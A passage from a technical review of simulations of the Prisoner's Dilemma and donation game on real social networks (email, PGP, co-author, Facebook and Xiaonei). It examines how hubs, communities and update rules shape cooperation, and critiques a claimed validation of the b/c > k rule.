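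The starting point mattered here too. In the original run, a single flip reduced cooperation from about 65% to about 35%, a change that had seemed impossible when starting from the moments tested.

### Hubs with few ties to one another

Holme and colleagues attribute the plateaus and steps to two features of the networks. Degrees are very unequal, so one player's change of strategy can spread to many others, and the largest hubs lack ties to one another. If the hubs were all neighbours, they would follow the same strategy and so would most of the population, and cooperation would show either small fluctuations or steps involving almost everyone.

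To check the second feature, they counted the ties among the ten best-connected people in each large network and in randomised versions that kept each person's number of ties. On the dating site, the ten averaged 1.6 ties to the other nine, against 6.0 expected by chance. The figures were 1.8 against 4.9 for email and 1.2 against 1.9 for nioki.com.

The evidence is weaker for the other two networks. On nioki.com the shortfall is only three or four ties, and the choice of ten people was arbitrary. The email shortfall may arise partly because Kiel's logs covered only mail to or from student accounts. Ties between two outside addresses therefore could not appear in the data, but randomisation can create them.

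It is also unclear whether hubs avoid one another offline. Holme, Edling and Liljeros found that scientists with many co-authors tended to write papers with one another.

A check on randomised copies of the networks supports the explanation. When Holme and colleagues ran the game on these copies, they saw spikes but no plateaus, a result they cite from work that was then unpublished. Unequal degrees therefore seem to be enough to produce spikes, while plateaus seem to depend on who is tied to whom.

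In a more specific check, Holme and colleagues generated Barabási–Albert graphs with 20,000 players and about 60,000 ties, then edited only the ties among the largest hubs. Removing every tie among the top ten gave the closest match to the measured networks. Removing those among the top 100 made steps so frequent that the plateaus blurred together. When they added every missing tie among the top ten, the steps disappeared, the spikes became larger and wider, and cooperation between spikes was high. Ten players can share at most 45 ties, so a tiny edit changed the whole pattern. However, Holme and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye and did not fit the model to any particular network.

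Later simulations suggest that ties between hubs also affect the average level of cooperation. In *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021) rewired scale-free graphs of 1,024 players without changing anyone's degree, and had players update their strategies by proportional imitation. Cooperation was highest when an index of ties between high-degree players was at 35–45% of its maximum.

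Perc, Szolnoki and Szabó (2008), in *Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation*, also found that an intermediate amount of contact between influential players was best for cooperation. They used a grid where 12% of players were especially influential. At T = 2, cooperation peaked when these players tried to pass their strategy to a distant influential player 3% of the time. With less contact, influential cooperators could die out before converting influential defectors, while more contact made the population behave more like a well-mixed one. So the shortage of ties among hubs on the dating site doesn't by itself show whether its average cooperation should be high or low.

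### Why one average can mislead

Suppose a network spends half its time near 35% cooperation and half near 65%. Its long-run average is 50%, even though it may rarely be at that level. The average is reproducible, but a histogram or a plot over time would be much more informative.

The usual method of averaging over many runs without mutation could hide these jumps. Under Holme and colleagues' rule, each run could stay on the first plateau it reached, and the average would then combine several plateaus into one number. Two networks could also have the same average even if cooperation stays near it in one and jumps between extremes in the other.

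Holme and colleagues report similar behaviour over a broad range of temptations and mutation rates, but they did not vary the copying rule, the summed payoffs or S. Simultaneous updating is a particular concern because, as Szabó and Fáth note, regular blinking patterns on a grid disappear when players update one at a time. The karate club's cycle can disappear too. If member 31 updates first, the administrator's payoff rises to 7 before anyone else updates, and the club stays at 21 cooperators.

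The spikes may be more robust. *Dynamic instabilities induced by asymmetric influence*, an earlier paper by much of the same group (Kim, Trusina and colleagues), models one highly influential player on a grid and averages payoffs instead of summing them. Cooperation still collapsed suddenly whenever that player did very well by defecting. The collapses also occurred when players updated in random order, but were rarer and milder.

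Mutation might merge the plateaus if it were frequent enough. *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks* (2017) found that, on Barabási–Albert graphs, mutation destroyed cooperating hubs and replaced two alternative outcomes with one lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors.

Holme and colleagues suggest that careful observation of real groups could reveal the same kind of instability. That would require people to imitate their successful contacts roughly as the simulated players do, but *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) found that similar imitation rules do not reproduce how people play in network experiments.

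## Email, encryption-key and co-author networks: why similar statistics give different cooperation

In *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*, Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008) ran nearly the same game as Holme and colleagues had in 2003, but without the random flips and on two other measured networks. As the temptation T rose, cooperation collapsed on one network and hardly changed on the other. The two networks have almost the same clustering, so clustering doesn't explain the difference.

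### The email and PGP networks

The email network comes from the University Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, Spain. Two addresses share a tie if each sent the other at least one email. The other network links users of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program. Identities are easy to forge online, so PGP users vouch for one another. One user certifies another by signing that person's public encryption key, as *Macro- and Micro-structure of Trust Networks* explains. Two users share a tie if each signed the other's key.

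| | Email | PGP |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,133 | 10,680 |
| Mean degree | 9.62 | 4.55 |
| Average clustering coefficient | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Degree correlation | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Share of people with k ties | Falls exponentially, as e^(−k/9.2) | Falls as k^−2.63 up to 40 ties, then as k^−4 |

The degree correlation is positive when well-connected people tend to have ties with one another. The mean degrees come from *Community connectivity and heterogeneity* (2008), a follow-up by the same three researchers. Lozano and colleagues call the two networks similar in their global statistics. This description fits clustering well but degrees less well, since email users have twice as many ties on average as PGP users and the PGP network has a longer tail of hubs.

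The game has S = 0, T between 1 and 2, and summed payoffs. Half the players cooperate at the start, and all players then simultaneously copy their highest-earning neighbour. Lozano and colleagues ran each population for 750 rounds, averaged cooperation over the next 500, and repeated this 1,000 times for each value of T.

### What randomisation does to the two curves

On the email network, nearly everyone cooperated when T was just above 1, and only about 15% did when T was close to 2. On the PGP network, cooperation varied by at most 10% over the range, except at T = 2.

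Lozano and colleagues then rewired both networks at random while keeping each person's number of ties. The two randomised networks gave similar curves, with a steepness between those of the two originals. The real email network had more cooperation than its randomised version near T = 1 and less near T = 2. The real PGP network had less cooperation than its randomised version at low T and more at high T.

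The rewired networks still differ in mean degree and hub size, but cooperation is similar on both, so differences in degree can't explain the gap between the originals. Who is connected to whom must also matter. Average clustering is an unlikely explanation because it is almost equal in the two networks. The remaining candidates are degree correlation, which is three times as high for PGP, and larger structures such as communities.

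### Local hubs and ties between communities

Lozano and colleagues favour communities as the explanation. They found the communities with an algorithm that looks for the division of the network with the highest modularity, which is the share of ties inside communities minus the share expected if the same people had formed their ties at random. In the six-person network from the first section, the two trios contain six of the seven ties, or 0.86. The expected share is 0.5, so the modularity is 0.36.

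The email communities have many ties to one another, and their members have fairly equal numbers of ties. The PGP communities have few ties to one another, and many of them centre on a local hub, a person with far more ties than the other members. Lozano and colleagues measured this inequality as the relative gap in number of ties between a community's best-connected member and its average member. The gap was about 5 in the email communities and ranged from 5 to 35 in the PGP ones.

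A local hub can make T irrelevant. Suppose a hub and its 12 contacts all cooperate, so the hub earns 12. One contact is also tied to an outside defector, who has four cooperating neighbours and so earns 4T, or at most 8 for T up to 2. The hub earns more than the defector, so the contact keeps cooperating. In a community without a hub, the best-paid cooperator the contact sees might earn only 6, and the contact would then defect once T passes 1.5.

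Communities of defectors can last too. If a member copies an outside cooperator with a high payoff, its defecting neighbours have no reason to copy it, so cooperation stops at the bridge. Hub B's followers had no reason to switch in the earlier two-hub example either. If most communities keep the strategy they settled on early, overall cooperation will stay at an intermediate level whatever T is, much as it does on the PGP network.

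The follow-up paper adds some evidence from changes over time. Cooperation in different email communities tended to rise and fall together, while cooperation in the PGP communities cycled with different periods. On both networks, some people kept switching between cooperation and defection for many values of T, so the two curves average over continuing change. The email network had more of these people, probably because more of its members sit on a boundary between communities.

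### Four artificial networks

To test this account, Lozano and colleagues built networks of 10,000 people in 75 equal communities. They built the communities as either Erdős–Rényi graphs, which have fairly even degrees, or Barabási–Albert graphs, which have local hubs. They then added either many or few random ties between communities.

| Inside each community | Ties between communities | Cooperation as T rises |
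|---|---|---|
| Even degrees | Many (like email) | Falls somewhat more than on the real email network |
| Local hubs | Few (like PGP) | Stays near 50% |
| Local hubs | Many | Stays high |
| Even degrees | Few | Starts lower and falls more sharply |

The email-like and PGP-like networks reproduced the shapes of the two real curves, although their cooperation was generally lower. The match is more impressive because the artificial networks resemble the real ones in few other ways. For example, their clustering coefficients are all below 0.1, and the ones with local hubs have negative degree correlations. Lozano and colleagues conclude that local hubs make cooperation less sensitive to T, while ties between communities increase cooperation. The second conclusion is less secure, since *Prisoner's Dilemma on community networks* reports that cooperation benefits from fewer ties both within and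 between communities.

The test also changes something besides hubs. By the published settings, a person has about 20 ties inside a community with even degrees and only about 6 inside one with a local hub. More ties per person usually make cooperation harder to sustain, so some of the apparent benefit of hubs may come from the lower density. (The settings also include a 5% chance of a tie between any two people in different communities of the email-like network. This would give everyone almost 500 outside ties and drown the communities, so it is probably a misprint.)

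Another doubt about the 50% level on the PGP-like network is that it may reflect the starting mix, in which half the players cooperated, more than any advantage of cooperation. This would happen if each community simply followed its hub and half the hubs happened to begin as cooperators. Lozano and colleagues varied the starting share from 30% to 70% on the two real networks, but not on the artificial ones, and found fairly stable results on the real PGP network.

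### Dead ends for cooperation

In *Topological Traps Control Flow on Real Networks*, Roca, Lozano and colleagues (2010) returned to the email and PGP networks with a wider range of S and T. They concentrated on the Stag Hunt, in which T is below 1 and S is below 0. Both players do best when they both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets the lowest payoff. On the usual model networks, either everybody ends up cooperating or everybody ends up defecting. On the PGP network, cooperators and defectors coexisted over a wide range of payoffs, whether players copied the neighbour with the highest payoff or used proportional imitation.

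Roca and colleagues then rewired the PGP network, preserving more of its structure each time. The mixture disappeared when they preserved only each person's number of ties. It almost disappeared when they also preserved how often people with given numbers of ties were neighbours, so the degree correlation can't explain it. The mixture survived when they preserved these patterns among connected groups of three. Rewiring only the people with seven or fewer ties removed most of it.

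They attribute the mixture to "topological traps", places where a well-connected cooperator has only one route to some less-connected people and cooperation stalls, as it did at the bridge in the example above. Most PGP users, unlike most email users, lie on routes with no alternative. This explanation is more specific than the community one, because a trap needs unequal degrees and a lack of detours but not a boundary between two communities. However, the careful rewirings used only the Stag Hunt, so the claim that traps also flatten the PGP curve in the Prisoner's Dilemma is still an inference.

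Roca and colleagues found that randomising the email network made essentially no difference, whereas the 2008 study found differences at both ends of the range of T. The later comparison covers four kinds of game and the earlier one only the line S = 0, so a modest effect could appear in one but not the other. Either way, the evidence that arrangement matters is stronger for PGP than for email.

### Hubs that link communities

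In the artificial networks of 2008, ties between communities joined random members. *Establishing social cooperation* (Cooper, Lewis-Pye and colleagues, 2017) connects communities through hubs instead. Each community has one designated hub tied to other hubs, and an adjustable share of the other members' ties stay inside the community. In each round, every player compares payoffs with one random neighbour and nearly always copies that neighbour if the neighbour earned more.

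When ordinary members formed ties only within their own community, almost everyone cooperated at T = 1.7 in networks of 30,000 people, and about 94% did at T = 2. The result held even with more than 40 ties per person. But on Barabási–Albert graphs, cooperation fell quickly as the mean degree rose above 4, and at a mean degree of 8, runs produced either high or low cooperation.

To find the reason, Cooper and colleagues fixed the hub's strategy in a single community. A defecting hub always led to universal defection, and a cooperating hub usually led to universal cooperation. As in the two-hub example, defecting hubs earn more only at first. One round later, cooperating hubs earn more on average, and neighboring defecting hubs start to copy them.

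This may explain why cooperation in the PGP-like network of 2008 stayed near 50%. Its few ties between communities mostly joined ordinary members, so a defecting hub seldom had a successful cooperating hub to copy.

Real networks may not meet the model's conditions, and Cooper and colleagues did not test it on any measured network. In the model, when people had more than about four ties each, cooperation was high only if nearly all of an ordinary member's ties stayed inside the community. Cooperation fell as the share of ties reserved for the community rose from zero to half, and recovered only above half. Moreover, the largest hubs on the dating site Holme and colleagues studied had few ties to one another.

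### One defector in the right place

In a follow-up, Lozano and colleagues started from universal cooperation and tested how many defectors it takes to destroy it. They made defectors of the people with the highest betweenness, meaning those who lie on the most shortest paths between others. As before, everyone copied the neighbour with the highest payoff.

On the email network, a single defector in the most central position could lead everyone to defect if T was high enough. Making defectors of about six people, 0.5% of the addresses, was enough at any T. On the PGP network, it took 2,670 people, about a quarter of the population. Choosing the people with the most ties instead of the most central gave very similar results.

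More defectors did not always do more damage to the email network. Lozano and colleagues explain this with a group of 13 people: a central person tied to three heads, each with three followers.

- **One defector, in the centre:** The centre earns 3T and each head earns 3, so the heads defect, and their followers copy them. Nobody cooperates in the end.
- **Two defectors, the centre and one head:** The centre now has only two cooperating contacts and earns 2T. If T is below 1.5, the other two heads earn more than that and keep cooperating. The centre soon copies them, and ten of the 13 end up cooperating. If T is above 1.5, everyone defects.
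- **Three defectors, the centre and two heads:** The centre earns only T, so the last head keeps cooperating and later wins the centre back. Five people end up cooperating at any T.

Two neighbouring defectors take income from each other's reach, which makes both less attractive to copy.

The artificial networks matched the real ones only in part. Cooperation fell quickly on the email-like network and was more resilient on the PGP-like one. But on the PGP-like network it declined gradually as the number of defectors grew, whereas on the real PGP network it fell abruptly. Lozano and colleagues think their model still lacks some ingredient.

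### Co-authors

Lozano and colleagues avoided co-author networks because two people can write a paper together without ever speaking. Luthi, Pestelacci and Tomassini (2007) did use one in *Evolutionary Dilemmas in a Social Network*, with 942 researchers in genetic programming, a branch of computer science. Their players follow proportional imitation, and the results are averages over 50 runs of 16,000 rounds each.

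They also varied P, the payoff for mutual defection, which is 0 in most of the studies above. At T = 1.3, raising P from 0.1 to 0.2 cut cooperation from about 73% to about 15%. If we rescale the payoffs so that P is again 0, S falls from −0.11 to −0.25 while T rises only from 1.33 to 1.38. The conversion is rough, because shifting payoffs by a constant can change the outcome when degrees are unequal. Still, the drop fits the earlier prediction that losses to defectors hurt cooperation more than temptation does.

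Members of a tightly knit community mostly ended up with the same strategy. A cooperator among defectors tended to switch back and forth, defecting under its neighbours' influence and cooperating again after copying a contact elsewhere with a high payoff. When cooperation was common, cooperators also held most of the best-connected positions. *Cooperation and community structure in social networks* (Luthi, Pestelacci and Tomassini, 2008), a longer paper that adds model networks, describes this clustering as strategies condensing into the existing communities.

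To test stability, Luthi and colleagues let the population settle and then switched some cooperators to defection. Switching one person had no lasting effect. When they switched a well-connected cooperator and all its cooperating neighbours at P = 0.1 and T = 1.5, cooperation sometimes fell a long way, but it moved back towards its earlier level in every run they show. At T of 1.7 and 1.9, cooperation fluctuated more but also tended to recover.

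This result doesn't show that co-author networks are sturdier than the email network, where one defector could be enough to undermine cooperation, because the two tests started from different conditions. The email test began with universal cooperation, used the copy-the-best rule and placed the defector in the worst possible position. The co-author population already contained defectors and had reached a balance with them.

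A shared strategy within each community does not prove that communities raise cooperation, since imitation alone would make close neighbours alike. Comparing the network with a randomised one is more informative. Wu, Rong and Yang (2014) did this in *Community structure benefits the fixation of cooperation under strong selection*, using a network of 379 network scientists with 914 ties. In each round, every player either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probability proportional to the fitness of the player who holds it. They measured the share of 100,000 runs that ended with everybody cooperating.

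When payoffs alone determined fitness, more runs ended in full cooperation on the real network than on copies with the same degrees but without the communities. This benefit did not appear under weak selection. Wu and colleagues explain that a community of cooperators gives its members steady payoffs, which help them survive repeated invasions. The copies also lost triangles, which may have contributed to the difference.

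### How much depends on the copying rule

The main contrast between email and PGP rests on two networks and a rule with little randomness. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) shows that the arrangement of links strongly affects cooperation under this rule, even without hubs. It compares a grid with a random graph, each with 10,000 players and exactly eight neighbours per player. At T = 1.6, about 43% of players on the grid cooperated after 100 rounds, compared with on the order of 0.1% on the random graph.

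The few stable cooperators on the random graph nearly all belonged to star-shaped groups, most often one cooperator and its eight neighbours, surrounded by defectors. The middle player earns 8. The outer members earn only 1 each, but they keep cooperating because they copy the middle player. The defectors next to them earn at least T, so they have no reason to switch. The middle player acts as a local hub, and the star lasts because everyone copies their highest-scoring neighbour. Under proportional imitation, an outer member might copy a defector instead, and the star could break up.

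The copy-the-best rule could exaggerate the protection from local hubs. Lozano and colleagues checked this by repeating their simulations with a proportional rule. Cooperation fell more abruptly on the email network and somewhat more steeply on the PGP network, but the contrast between the two networks remained. They also found that small negative values of S made no qualitative difference.

The update rule can have a much larger effect on the level of cooperation. Antonioni and Tomassini (2012), in *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness*, simulated 4,000 players on model networks with high clustering, communities and a positive degree correlation. Payoffs were summed, and one player updated at a time. Average cooperation across the Prisoner's Dilemma range (T from 1 to 2 and S from −1 to 0) was 13.5% under proportional imitation and more than 50% when players copied the neighbour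 with the highest payoff.

Simultaneous updating is less of a concern for the overall level of cooperation. In Antonioni and Tomassini's simulations, having players update one at a time raised cooperation under the copy-the-best rule and changed it little under proportional imitation. Updating one at a time could still alter the synchronised cycles that Lozano and colleagues saw in the email communities.

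Summed payoffs are a more serious limitation, as they are for the scale-free result. Lozano and colleagues defend summing by arguing that people can judge a neighbour's total success more easily than their success per contact. When Antonioni and Tomassini averaged payoffs under proportional imitation, almost all players defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the networks had clustering and communities.

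## Facebook friendships at Caltech and the rule that benefit over cost must exceed mean degree

Cameron and Cintrón-Arias tried to test the field's best-known formula on a network of Facebook friends at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech): under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours, k. Most of the simulations on email, PGP and co-author networks could not test this threshold because they varied the temptation T. Cameron and Cintrón-Arias concluded that the Caltech network validates the rule, but their simulations had little chance of contradicting it.

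### Where the rule comes from

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule in 2006 for networks where everybody has k neighbours. Suppose somebody drops their strategy, and a cooperator and a defector among the neighbours compete to fill the empty place. Both received the same amount from that place, so it cancels out. Each also receives b from every cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours, but only the cooperator loses kc. The outcome therefore depends on how many more cooperating neighbours the cooperator has than the defector.

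Under weak selection, the answer is one, on average. Let q_C be the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates and q_D the chance that a defector's neighbour does. When a cooperator replaces a defector, the newcomer has one cooperating neighbour for certain, the one it copied, and about (k − 1)q_D others. The network gains that many ties between cooperators. When a defector replaces a cooperator, the copied neighbour is a defector, and the network loses about (k − 1)q_C such ties. Payoffs barely affect copying, so the two kinds of replacement are almost equally common, and gains and losses balance when

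1 + (k − 1)q_D = (k − 1)q_C, or q_C − q_D = 1/(k − 1).

The cooperator's lead over the defector is then

b(k − 1)(q_C − q_D) − kc = b − kc,

which is positive if b/c is greater than k.

The extra neighbour is easy to see on a ring, where k = 2. Suppose cooperators fill one long stretch and defectors fill the rest. When someone at the border drops their strategy, their two neighbours compete to replace it. One is a cooperator whose other neighbour also cooperates, and the other is a defector whose other neighbour also defects. The cooperator's payoff is higher by b − 2c.

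The full calculation in Ohtsuki and colleagues' supplement also gives the chance that everybody ends up cooperating when a share y of N players cooperates at the start. For the donation game it simplifies to

y + (wN/2)(b − kc)y(1 − y),

where w is the strength of selection. If b/c equals k, the second term is zero and the chance is y, the same as if payoffs had no influence.

The rule depends on how players update. If a player can also keep its own strategy, in proportion to its fitness, the threshold rises to k + 2. Under birth-death updating, where a player chosen in proportion to fitness replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation. The competitors are then a neighbouring cooperator and defector. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, so both receive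 the same benefits and only the cooperator bears the cost.

### When people have unequal numbers of friends

The derivation assumes weak selection, no triangles, the same number of neighbours, k, for every player, and a population much larger than k. It uses pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbouring pairs share a strategy and ignores larger groups. Wang and colleagues explain that the method therefore does not apply to networks with triangles, where two neighbours of a player also influence each other.

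Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule by simulating populations of 100 and 500 at w = 0.01, with a million runs for each setting. The fit was excellent when every individual had the same number of neighbours. For random and scale-free graphs, they replaced k with the mean degree, which simulation supports but the derivation does not cover. The fit was worse on these graphs, especially at a mean degree of 10. A benefit-to-cost ratio above k generally looked necessary but not quite sufficient.

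Konno (2010), in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks*, argues that the mean degree is the wrong average. The competitors for an empty place are somebody's neighbours, and neighbours have more ties than average because well-connected people are neighbours of many others. Konno's threshold is the mean degree of neighbours, which equals

mean degree + (variance of degree)/(mean degree)

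if the degrees of neighbours are uncorrelated. The gap between the two averages can be large. In the six-person star from the first section, the mean degree is 1.7, but the formula gives 3.

On an Erdős–Rényi graph, Konno's threshold is only one more than the mean degree. On a typical scale-free graph, it keeps growing with the size of the network, so cooperation becomes harder to favour. Konno's simulations agreed well with the formula, but they used 600 or 700 players and scale-free graphs with much smaller hubs than the Barabási–Albert model produces.

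More recent work also finds that hubs raise the threshold. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) compares three kinds of network with a mean degree of about 4 and finds the highest critical ratio on Barabási–Albert graphs. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) calculates thresholds exactly and shows that even the full list of degrees does not determine whether cooperation succeeds.

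These results contradict the earlier prediction that hubs help cooperation. Konno suggests that the rules of the game explain the difference. In the donation game, for example, a cooperating hub gives up c for every tie, whereas in the scale-free simulations with S = 0 it loses nothing to defectors. Weak selection also removes most of the advantage a hub gets from a high total payoff.

### The Caltech simulations

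The friendship data come from Traud, Kelsic and colleagues' *Comparing Community Structure to Characteristics in Online Collegiate Social Networks* (2008). Facebook gave them an anonymised snapshot of five American universities from September 2005. Two users are tied if one requested a friendship and the other confirmed it.

Caltech had 1,099 users, of whom 762 belonged to the largest connected group. They shared 16,651 ties, which gives a mean degree of 43.7. The average clustering coefficient was 0.41, the highest of the five universities. Traud and colleagues found 12 communities, which corresponded closely to Caltech's student residences, called "Houses".

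The network violates every structural assumption behind the rule. A typical user was friends with about 6% of the connected group, so the population was not enormously larger than k. Triangles were common. Degrees followed a roughly exponential distribution, in which the variance is about the square of the mean, so Konno's formula would put the threshold near 87, twice the mean degree. This estimate is rough because it assumes an exactly exponential distribution.

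Cameron and Cintrón-Arias first ran the donation game on small-world networks of 1,000 players for comparison. They started with a ring where each player had four neighbours and rewired none, 10% or all of the ties. The benefit was 1.8 and the cost 0.3, so b/c was 6, above the mean degree of 4. On the Caltech network they used a benefit of 150 and a cost of 1. They ran the game 100 times on every network, for a million steps each time, and updated one player at each step by the death-birth rule. The initial number of cooperators was random, and w was 0.5.

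| Network | Mean degree | b/c | Lowest run | Middle half of runs | Median | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, no rewiring | 4 | 6 | 70% | 77–82% | 79% | 87% |
| 10% rewired | 4 | 6 | 59% | 65–70% | 68% | 76% |
| Fully rewired | 4 | 6 | 59% | 64–68% | 66% | 74% |
| Caltech | 43.7 | 150 | 22% | 71–90% | 84% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of cooperators at the end of a run. On the small-world networks, cooperation fell as rewiring broke up triangles, and most of the drop came with the first 10% of rewiring. Cooperation also fell with rewiring in Masuda and Aihara's simulations, which used a different copying rule.

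Cooperation was higher at Caltech but varied much more, with the middle half of runs covering a range about four times as wide. In a few runs, cooperation dropped suddenly and then recovered. Cameron and Cintrón-Arias compare these drops to those Kim and colleagues found when one very influential player defected.

The small-world networks are a poor comparison for Caltech because they differ from it in too many ways. Caltech has far more ties per person, more unequal degrees, and community structure. Its b/c is also 3.4 times the mean degree, compared with 1.5 times on the small-world networks. We therefore can't tell whether the higher median comes from the friendship network or from the higher b/c relative to mean degree. Degree-preserving randomised copies of the Caltech network, played at the same b/c, would have been more informative.

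### Why the result doesn't validate the rule

Cameron and Cintrón-Arias describe b/c > mean degree as a necessary condition for selection to favour cooperation, and they treat the 84% median as validation of it. The condition could be refuted only if cooperation succeeded without it, but they never tried a b/c below the mean degree. Their main runs used a b/c of 150, and their preliminary runs used values from one to ten times the mean degree. If the real threshold on this network were 20, cooperation could have done just as well at 150.

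The preliminary runs are more useful than the main ones. When b/c equalled the mean degree, cooperation fell to less than about 10% after a million steps, even in runs that started with half the population cooperating. If payoffs had no influence, the average share in those runs would have stayed near half, so selection opposed cooperation. Cooperation rose steadily with b/c and passed 70% once b/c was at least twice the mean degree. Cooperation is therefore unlikely to do well when b/c is below the mean degree, although nobody ran that case.

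These runs fit a break-even point between 44 and 88. They can't distinguish Konno's higher threshold from the mean-degree rule, if we allow that exceeding the mean degree may not be enough. Each setting also had only ten runs, and most lasted 100,000 steps, or roughly 100 updates per person. When b/c equaled the mean degree, the average was still above 10% after 100,000 steps and lower in the longer runs, so some of the other values may not have settled either.

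Strong selection is a more basic problem. A cooperator with 44 friends, half of whom cooperate, earns 22 × 150 − 44 = 3,256. At w = 0.5 that gives a fitness of about 1,629, of which only 0.5 is the baseline that every player receives. Weak selection requires payoffs to add very little to the baseline. Even w = 0.01, the value Ohtsuki and colleagues used on much sparser networks, would not make selection weak here.

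If half of each person's friends cooperated, a person with 120 friends in the Caltech runs would be about ten times as likely to be copied as a person with 12. Under weak selection, they would be almost equally likely to be copied. Summing payoffs therefore gave hubs a large influence, as it does in the scale-free simulations. This influence may have sustained cooperation independently of the rule.

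The rule concerns the chance that a lone cooperator's strategy takes over, whereas Cameron and Cintrón-Arias measured the share of cooperators after a million steps. At least three-quarters of the Caltech runs still contained both strategies then. By a rough calculation, random copying alone would have left a well-mixed population of about 760 with only one strategy by that point in more than 90% of runs. The lasting mixture is another sign that selection was not weak.

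(At least one run did end with everybody cooperating, since the highest reported share is 1.0000. This is hard to square with Cameron and Cintrón-Arias's remark that defectors do not seem to die out in this version of the game.)

### Who was in the simulated network?

Cameron and Cintrón-Arias give the size of the Caltech network as 1,099 and its mean degree as 44, but the mean of 43.7 applies only to the 762 people in the largest connected group. Spread over all 1,099 users, the same ties give a mean of about 30. If the simulation included everyone, b/c was almost one and a half times the true mean in the runs where it was described as "equal to the mean degree".

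The published results suggest that the simulation may have used a network of 769 people rather than 1,099. The lowest share of cooperators was 0.2185, which matches 168 people out of 769. No whole number of people out of 1,099, or out of the 762 in the largest connected group, rounds to that share. The reported median and quartiles also fit 769. If the simulation did use this slightly larger version of the network, the mean degree would be close to 44, and 1,099 would be an error in the description.

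It matters whether the network included people without friends, because death-birth updating gives them nobody to copy. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (2023) notes that a model can avoid this problem by updating only people with at least one neighbour. The procedure in Cameron and Cintrón-Arias's appendix covers neither this case nor a total fitness of exactly zero, which arises whenever all of a person's neighbours follow the same strategy. The obvious solution to the second is for the person to adopt that strategy, and the code may well have done so.

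The appendix does cover negative fitness, but its rule is odd. It adds up the fitness of the cooperating neighbours and, separately, of the defecting neighbours. If one total is negative and the other positive, the chance of adopting each strategy is proportional to the absolute value of its total. Suppose the only cooperating neighbour has 43 other friends, all defectors. Its fitness is 0.5 − 0.5 × 43 = −21. If the defecting neighbours have a total of 21, the person is equally likely to choose either strategy. If the cooperator's fitness were even lower, the person would be more likely to cooperate than to defect.

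This could help cooperation survive when it is rare. It probably has little effect on the 84% median, because at b = 150 a single cooperating friend gives most cooperators positive fitness. The low shares at b/c equal to the mean degree are more open to doubt, but the published results don't show how often the situation arose.

### A test that could fail

A fair test would use the 762 connected people, a very small w, and values of b/c on both sides of 44. Each run would continue until everybody had the same strategy.

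The runs can start with half the population cooperating, which requires far fewer runs than starting with a single cooperator. On a network of 762, a lone cooperator's strategy takes over about once in 762 runs when payoffs have no influence, so detecting a small change in that rate takes a huge number of runs. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) proves that, when everybody has the same number of neighbours, the critical ratio is the same for a lone cooperator as for any fixed number of randomly placed cooperators. A smaller set of runs with a lone cooperator could check whether this also holds at Caltech.

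The table uses the fixation formula to show roughly what share of runs should end in full cooperation if the threshold is the mean degree, and if it is the rough estimate from Konno's formula. It assumes a cost of 1 and w = 0.00001, which keeps the contribution of payoffs to fitness at a few percent for most people.

| b/c | Threshold of 44 | Threshold of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 48% | 44% |
| 66 | 52% | 48% |
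| 110 | 56% | 52% |

The middle row matters most, because the two thresholds put the result on opposite sides of 50%. With 10,000 runs, the standard error would be about half a percentage point, small enough to tell 52% from 48%. More than 50% full cooperation at b/c = 22 would be evidence against both thresholds. The percentages don't account for triangles or communities, so their exact size matters less than where the results cross 50%.

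Repeating the test on degree-preserving randomised copies would then show whether the arrangement of friendships moves that point.

### How mild the dilemma has to be

Even if the rule holds, cooperation on a network this dense requires a very high b/c. In the notation with T and S, a b/c of 150 corresponds to T = 1.007 and S = −0.007, so defecting against a cooperator yields less than 1% more than mutual cooperation. When b/c equals the mean degree, the gain is only about 2%. The 84% median therefore comes from a game in which players have very little reason to defect.

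The other four universities that Traud and colleagues studied had mean degrees between 85 and 103. *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph*, by Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, reports an average of about 190 friends across all of Facebook in May 2011. To meet the rule there, the benefit of an act of help would have to exceed about 190 times its cost. The median user had only 99 friends, so degrees were very unequal, and Konno's threshold would be even higher.

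Few everyday favours are worth that much more than they cost. Ohtsuki and colleagues suggest that people may have many connections but only a few strong ones, so the effective number of neighbours, and with it the required ratio, could be small. This is plausible, but a list of Facebook friends doesn't show which ties are strong.

### Students on Xiaonei

In *Social dilemmas in an online social network*, Fu, Chen and colleagues had already simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma on another student network, Xiaonei, a Chinese social networking site that opened at selected universities in late 2005. Its connected part had 396,836 users, with a mean degree of 17.9 and an average clustering coefficient of 0.27. About 12% of users had only one tie, and the number of ties among the best-connected users followed a power law.

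Fu and colleagues ran the game on a sample of 9,677 users, with S = 0, T between 1 and 2, and summed payoffs. Half the players cooperated at the start. In each round, every player picked one neighbour at random and copied them with a probability that depended on the difference in payoff. The rule had very little noise, so players almost always copied a neighbour who was clearly ahead, and copied one who had earned 0.1 less only about 0.7% of the time. Fu and colleagues discarded the first 20,000 rounds, averaged cooperation over the next 1,000, and repeated this 100 times for each value of T.

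Cooperation declined as T rose but never disappeared. At T = 1.9, about 10% of players still cooperated on average. Cooperation was lower than on Barabási–Albert graphs, especially when T was close to 1.

Averages over runs can mislead at low T, as they can on the dating site that Holme and colleagues studied. For T below 1.4, about half the runs ended with everybody cooperating, while some of the others ended with little cooperation. The runs differed only in where the first cooperators happened to be and in the chance events that followed. Above 1.4, most runs ended with a large majority of defectors.

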